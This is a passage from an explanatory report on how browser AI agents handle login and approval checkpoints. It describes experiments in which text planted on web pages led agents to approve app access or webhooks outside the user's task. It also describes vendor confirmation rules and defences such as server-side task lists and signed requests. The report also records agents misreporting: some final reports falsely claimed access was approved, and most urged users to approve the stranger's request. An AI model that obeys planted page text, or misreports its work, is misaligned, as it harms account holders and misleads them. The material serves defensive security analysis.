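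These rates are not reliable estimates for agents in general. Each combination of model, scenario and defence had five to ten runs, all on one test server, and neither model was among the strongest available by late 2026. The note's wording also mattered. On an earlier version of the pages, a less direct note in small print succeeded in four of ten runs with Haiku and none of ten with GPT-5.4. Still, the weakness isn't specific to these two models. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes steering four web agents, including OpenAI's Operator, with planted text that looked like help with the task.

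### The confused deputy

Hossen explains the result with an idea from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

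One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, found that it was, and let it overwrite the company's billing information.

The faulty step is hard to find, because the compiler needed permission to write its statistics and users needed to choose where their output went. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for each file. It was a "deputy" because it acted for others, and "confused" about whose authority applied.

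In Hossen's consent scenario, the agent acts with the authority of the user's session, but a stranger's note determines which application receives access. The service checks that the session is valid, but nothing checks whether the user chose that application. Cross-site request forgery also exploits this "ambient authority", which Barth described in cookies. The usual defences against forgery don't help, because they check that a request came from the site's own form, and the agent uses that form.

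Hardy's colleagues first let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify an object and give permission to use it. Instead of typing a file's name, the user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no such capability to hand over. For a browser agent, the equivalent would be a credential that works for one particular grant instead of a cookie that works for almost everything.

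### Comparing the request with the task

A simpler defence is to tell the agent whose instructions to follow. Hossen added a policy to Haiku's prompt stating that only the user's task could authorize an approval and that page text was untrusted. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded, and one of ten legitimate approvals failed. With so few runs, the attack's true success rate on these pages could be from about 35% to 93%.

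The same policy had done much better on the earlier pages, where only one of ten attacks succeeded. Those pages marked the planted note as untrusted in their code and used standard terms, such as "OAuth consent", that also appeared in the policy. The two versions differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. But a defence that works on a clearly labelled test page may do much worse on a real one, where an attacker has no reason to mark planted text as untrusted.

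Hossen then moved the check from the agent to the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorizes. For a consent screen, the list contains the application and the account. For a webhook, it contains the exact web address. The service compares each request with the list and refuses anything that isn't on it. If the task specifies nothing to approve, the list is empty.

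The planted notes misled the agents as often as before, and the agents sent the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs with this check. The service refused all 103 requests, including repeat attempts. It allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named it. In the two-workspace test, it blocked each of Haiku's attempts to approve the wrong one.

A mail provider could apply this to forwarding. If the user told an agent to "tidy up my online accounts", the provider would refuse every forwarding rule the agent tried to create, even one to the user's own second mailbox, because the task names no address. The user would have to restate the task with the address in it, which is a small burden and prevents text on a page from determining where the mail goes.

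Producing the list is the hard part. Hossen's program recognized only the task wordings used in the experiment and returned an empty list for anything else. Real users phrase tasks in many different ways, so a deployed system would need a more flexible interpreter, perhaps another AI model, and its errors would either block actions the user wanted or allow ones the user didn't. The list would also need to specify how much access an application may have. In the experiment, the service checked the level of access only against the application's own request, so an application could have asked for more than the user expected.

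The service also has to recognize that an agent is using the session, which is difficult, and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter. A company that runs agents on its own software controls both the agent and the service, so it could do this now. For webhooks, the browser could make the comparison instead, as in the *ceLLMate* design, because the outgoing request contains the full address. A consent screen is harder because the browser would need the service's record of which application is requesting access. AP2's mandates use a similar comparison for purchases, but with limits the buyer has signed.

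### If the service had also asked for a password

Hossen's test service required only a click, so the experiments show that a click proves little about what the account holder wants. They don't measure how many of the 73 attacks a password or passkey prompt would have stopped. GitHub puts both kinds of action, authorizing an application and creating a webhook, behind sudo mode, so the agents would have met such a prompt there unless a sudo window was already open.

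The experiments give some idea of what an agent might tell a user who came to answer the prompt. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step for the user. Two more reports wrongly said that the access had been approved. None of the reports mentioned that the note's request was outside the task.

A user who followed that advice would press "Approve access" themselves. As with the fingerprint in the lunch example, the confirmation would be genuine, but the user would give it only because the agent had passed on a stranger's suggestion. Hossen didn't test how often people would do this, but recommends that services tell users directly what they have allowed or refused, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's report.

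## What browser agents do when they reach a checkpoint

A checkpoint in the middle of a task usually needs something from the user, so the agent has to stop and ask them to step in. The companies that make browser agents decide how this happens and what an agent may do without asking. Their rules cover purchases and messages, which sites mostly leave without checkpoints. But the companies can change the rules at any time, and some rules depend on the same AI model that a planted note can mislead.

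### Whose session the agent uses

Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents that run in the user's everyday browser and inherit its sessions from agents that start with a clean browser, either on the user's computer or on a remote one. OpenAI offers both kinds. Its *Codex Chrome extension* describes an agent that works in the user's own Chrome, on sites such as Gmail where the user has already signed in. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that runs on a remote computer with its own cookies. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* covers one that runs on the user's computer but keeps its own sessions and waits while the user signs in.

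An agent that inherits a user's logged-in sessions skips the login pages it would meet in a clean browser and faces only the checkpoints inside those sessions. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot all work in a browser where the user may already have signed in to many sites. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* suggests that users who don't want the agent to inherit their sessions delete all cookies first or start with a new browser profile.

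### What each company lets its agent do

The table compares the cloud browser with four agents that work in the user's own browser. Its sources are the OpenAI and Microsoft pages above, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The information on Perplexity's browser, Comet, comes from a November 2025 news report in The Hans India, *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*, and from Morales's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*.

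| Agent | When a site wants a login | Saved passwords | Purchases, messages and account changes | Limits on sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | pauses and shows the user a form | none from the user's own browser | asks before payments, bookings and other commitments | asks before each new site by default |
| Claude in Chrome | asks the user, or a connected password manager | only through the password manager, after approval | can't buy; asks before changing permissions or granting access | adult and piracy sites blocked; asks before financial sites |
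| Gemini in Chrome | signs in if permitted, or hands over | yes, with permission for each site | user finalizes payments; asks before messages and data changes | asks before sites with sensitive financial or health data |
| Browse with Copilot | user takes control | no | asks for supervision of purchases and email | adult and gambling sites blocked; asks user to watch or take over on banking and email sites |
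| Comet | asks permission | through a password manager's extension | asks before purchases | employers can block sites or make them read-only |

On paper, none of these agents would complete the $40 purchase in the tidying example without its user. Claude would refuse, Gemini would leave the last step to the user, and the others would ask for approval or supervision. This is stricter than the card system's checks.

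How the agents handle mail forwarding is less clear. Gemini should ask, because Google wants it to get confirmation before submitting a form or modifying the user's data. Copilot may ask the user to watch, since the mailbox is on an email site. Claude needs permission to change "permissions settings" or grant authorizations, and a forwarding rule may or may not count as either.

The rules are also less firm than they appear in the table. Anthropic says Claude needs explicit permission for certain actions in every mode, but also describes a "Skip all approvals" mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask. These statements conflict, so a user who chooses that mode shouldn't count on a prompt. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, or ask the user to take over a step it could normally do itself.

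Perplexity announced that its Comet browser would ask before logins and purchases, but AI Agent Index's *Comet* reports that reviewers had not come across a situation in which the browser asked for approval. They may never have given it a task that should have triggered a request.

### Handing over the browser and getting it back

Suppose the tidying agent is working in ChatGPT's cloud browser and wants to correct the phone number on the shop account. The shop asks for the password again. OpenAI describes its hand-over for sign-in pages, and a password prompt in the middle of a session would presumably work much the same way:

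1. The agent reaches the password prompt and pauses.
2. A second AI model checks the request and the page for signs of phishing.
3. The user sees the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page.
4. The user types the password, and a one-time code if the shop wants one. Both go directly to the remote browser, and the agent's model doesn't see the password.
5. The shop checks the password and marks the session as recently authenticated.
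6. The agent resumes the task in that session.

If OpenAI's agent gets stuck, it asks the user to take over the whole browser. OpenAI captures no screenshots while the user is in control. Afterward, the agent tries to continue from where it stopped. Gemini has similar controls, labeled "Take over task" and "Give back task".

So the agent regains control of an elevated session, and neither OpenAI's nor Google's instructions include a step that ends the elevation first. If the shop has a sudo mode, the agent can use the time left in it. The procedure protects the password well but doesn't limit what the agent can do after the user types it.

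The cloud browser also keeps the user signed in for later tasks until the session expires, so an elevation could carry over into a second task started soon after the first. Clearing the shop's cookies in ChatGPT's settings prevents this, but the agent then needs a new login to do anything else at the shop.

As a simpler precaution, the user can change the phone number in their own browser. The cloud browser's session is separate, so it stays unelevated, and the agent can continue with the rest of the work.

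### Password managers that sign in for the agent

A password manager can fill in a login without revealing the password to the agent. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes a test release of this for Mac computers. When Claude reaches a login page, it asks 1Password for a login and can give a short reason. 1Password treats the reason as untrusted and shows the user the request with the matching logins. The user can approve the request, choose another login or refuse. To allow a login, the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check.

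1Password then fills in the form and submits it while the agent stops reading the page. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before the agent resumes reading. It fills in a login only on pages that match the website saved with that login, so it won't fill in a fake login page at another address. It also hides its buttons while an agent controls the tab, to keep the agent from using them to reach other logins.

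The site receives a correct password, and perhaps a correct one-time code, from the user's usual browser, as it would in any other login with a password manager. The user gave the fingerprint to 1Password, so the site has no signed evidence of it. A passkey response would at least have contained the user-verification flag.

It isn't clear whether an agent can answer two password prompts with one approval from the user. 1Password promises a new approval prompt for each request, but also keeps an approved login available until the agent's session ends, for up to nine hours. Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* reports that a task with many steps doesn't need a credential prompt at each one. If the agent can reuse the login, it could pass a second password prompt at the shop hours later without the user present. A checkpoint that also requires an authenticator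 code might not stop it, because 1Password can supply both the password and the code.

A passkey checkpoint would still need the user. According to Travis Media's *Is 1Password for Claude Safe?*, the integration doesn't cover passkeys.

Google's arrangement requires less of the user. Once they allow Gemini to sign in to a site through Google Password Manager, the permission lasts until they remove it. Gemini doesn't see the password either, but it can probably sign in again by itself if the site's session expires.

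In Comet, 1Password's extension fills in the login after the user takes an action. 1Password's principle is that "Authorization must be deterministic, not probabilistic", meaning that ordinary program code, not an AI model's judgement, should control the release of a password. This principle covers only the login, and 1Password acknowledges that what the agent does afterwards depends on the agent product's own safeguards.

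### Rules set by the site and rules set by the agent's maker

| | Site's checkpoint | Maker's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | the site | the maker, and often the user or their employer |
| Where it applies | one site, whoever is using the session | one agent, on every site it visits |
| What it mostly covers | control of the account | purchases, messages, deletions and permissions |
| If the model is misled | the site still demands proof, but the agent may obtain it | depends on whether program code or the model applies the rule |

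Each of the two kinds of rule covers some cases that the other misses. A shop that never asks for a password before a purchase still gets some protection from Gemini's rule about payments, but only when the customer uses Gemini. The shop can't check that the rule exists or that the agent followed it.

Makers can also change their rules quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* stated that the cloud browser worked only on public pages and could not sign in or pay. By late August it could sign in, according to Notebookcheck. A site that had relied on the earlier limit would have lost that protection within weeks.

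A rule can also disappear when its product is discontinued. OpenAI's browser Atlas paused on financial sites to make sure the user was watching, according to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI's instructions for the Chrome extension contain no mention of an equivalent pause.

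Users can relax many of the rules themselves. The Chrome extension has a setting, which OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk", that stops it from asking before it uses a website. Copilot's "Light" setting lets it act on most sites without asking. Users can't turn off a bank's request for a signed payment in this way.

Rules enforced in code hold up best when the model is misled. Edge keeps saved passwords and card details from Copilot, so text on a page can't make Copilot use them. A rule such as "ask before actions that are hard to reverse" is weaker, because it depends on a judgment about whether pressing "Save" is hard to reverse.

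Makers add separate checks to catch these errors. Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) describes checks for hidden instructions and for departures from the task, with a request for confirmation when the risk is higher. In its automatic mode, Claude reviews each action before taking it. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests that combined known techniques.

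That rate is very low, but Anthropic warns that new attack techniques might succeed more often, and an attacker can plant the same text on thousands of pages. The agent's maker also runs these checks, and a site has no way to repeat Anthropic's review. Hossen's server-side check, by contrast, could refuse a request that the agent had already sent.

### How often agents ask and users agree

A confirmation rule's effectiveness depends on how often the agent asks when it should and how often the user refuses a bad request. The makers' help pages give neither figure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no public information for 24 of 40 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact for the browser agents it reviewed.

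A request for approval prevents a wrong action only if the agent asks and the user refuses. If an agent asks before 90% of its wrong actions and the user refuses half of those requests, the rule stops only 45% of the wrong actions. Asking before 99% of them would raise this to just under 50%, so improving the agent achieves little if the user approves requests without reading them.

The second rate may well fall over time. South predicts that as agents become common, users will face thousands of authorization requests and start to approve them by reflex. The students in the app store experiment became much less careful even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. In "Manually approve" mode, Claude asks before each action unless the user allows everything on the site, so it could exceed that number in its first minute.

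Broader permission means fewer requests, but it gives the agent more access than any single step needs. South thinks this conflicts with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Anthropic's automatic mode is meant to avoid this tradeoff by having software review routine actions, so the user gets fewer prompts. This seems sensible, though its success depends on which actions the software refers to the user.

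### Requests that carry a signature

A site could treat agents differently if it knew which requests came from them. Web Bot Auth lets an agent's requests carry proof of where they came from. ChatGPT's cloud browser uses it, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains:

1. The cloud browser signs each request with a private key and adds the signature in headers, which are short fields that accompany a web request.
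2. One header, `Signature-Agent`, names ChatGPT as the source.
3. The site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches OpenAI's public key from a published address.
4. It checks the signature and applies whatever rule the site has chosen for ChatGPT.

This method won't misclassify a screen reader user as an agent, as a detector based on typing and pointer movements might. OpenAI currently presents the signature mainly as a way for sites to let the agent in.

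The signature shows that a request came from ChatGPT's browser, but not who was controlling the browser. Requests sent while the user takes over to type a password presumably carry the same signature, so the shop can't tell the user's part of the session from the agent's.

According to South, a service needs to establish both that the agent software is what it claims to be and that an authenticated user delegated this particular power to it. Web Bot Auth addresses only the first. For the second, the paper proposes an explicit "on-behalf-of" arrangement, in which the agent proves the limits of its authority and remains distinguishable from the user.

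Its detailed advice concerns agents that connect through application interfaces. For browser agents, South warns that the open web will need robust authentication of agents to avoid "lockdown". South also points out that a button press used to show clearly what a user wanted, whereas an agent turns the user's loose instruction in ordinary language into a button press.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents add headers to each request stating which agent is acting, whom it represents and what kind of use it intends, along with a token for the delegated authority. It recommends signing the headers because anyone can fake unsigned ones. But its example of an intent, "personal-use", would not distinguish a forwarding rule that the user wants from one that a stranger's note suggested.

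Few agents offer sites even basic proof of their identity. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, seven published a stable name and a list of network addresses that sites could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

### Asking the browser to fetch the user

Another approach is WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a page offer tools that an agent can call instead of clicking. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes how this works in ChatGPT's built-in browser. A shop might offer one tool that searches its products and another that updates the basket. ChatGPT can list the tools, see whether each one only reads information or makes changes, and call them in the user's signed-in session.

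A call to such a tool would be a fairly good sign to the shop that an agent is acting, so the shop could naturally request the user's attention at that point. In OpenAI's version, though, ChatGPT decides when to ask the user. It requests confirmation before purchases, deletions, messages and changes to account permissions, and it doesn't treat a website's instructions as permission for a sensitive action. OpenAI doesn't describe any way for the site to require a response from the user.

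Even if the shop left the email address out of its tools, the settings page would still need its own checkpoint, because ChatGPT may go back to ordinary clicking and typing when no suitable tool exists.

A site can already ask for the user with a passkey prompt, but that prompt doesn't describe the action. A general "ask the user" window that showed the site's own description of the action, such as the full forwarding address, would solve much of the problem if the agent couldn't press its buttons or change its text.

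### Agents that don't announce themselves

All of these proposals face the objection that an agent in the user's own browser doesn't need to identify itself, because it already looks like the user. OpenAI describes signed requests for its cloud browser, but its page on the Chrome extension doesn't mention them. The AI Agent Index found no published way to identify Comet, and cites outside reports that Comet gives sites the same browser name as Chrome.

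An agent that identifies itself can also lose access. OpenAI warns that a site may block the cloud browser even though the site works normally in the user's own browser. If sites block signed agents and give them extra prompts while unsigned agents pass as people, makers have a reason to leave their agents unsigned and users have a reason to prefer those agents.

Sites can make it worthwhile for agents to identify themselves. A shop could offer its tools only to signed agents, or exempt them from the CAPTCHAs and blocks it uses against unknown automation. This gives large companies a reason to cooperate, since their products work better when sites accept them. If the browser software adds the signature, as it does in the cloud browser, a planted note that misleads the model shouldn't remove it.

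Sites can also pressure the makers of agents that pass as people. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action in November 2025. HUMAN Security's *Perplexity Comet* describes the dispute as part of a wider challenge to agents that look like human sessions, though HUMAN sells tools for controlling such traffic and so benefits from the concern. For agents that don't identify themselves, sites can fall back on signals like those Wang and colleagues tested, which raise some false alarms and miss some agents.

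These replies work reasonably well for well-known agents and poorly for a program that someone writes for their own use. Such a program can run in an ordinary browser, has no reputation to protect, and gains little from a signature. A shop can reasonably use signatures to decide how to treat the agents that provide them, but a missing signature isn't evidence that a person is there. If the email address needs protection from every agent, its checkpoint has to work without knowing which requests come from agents.
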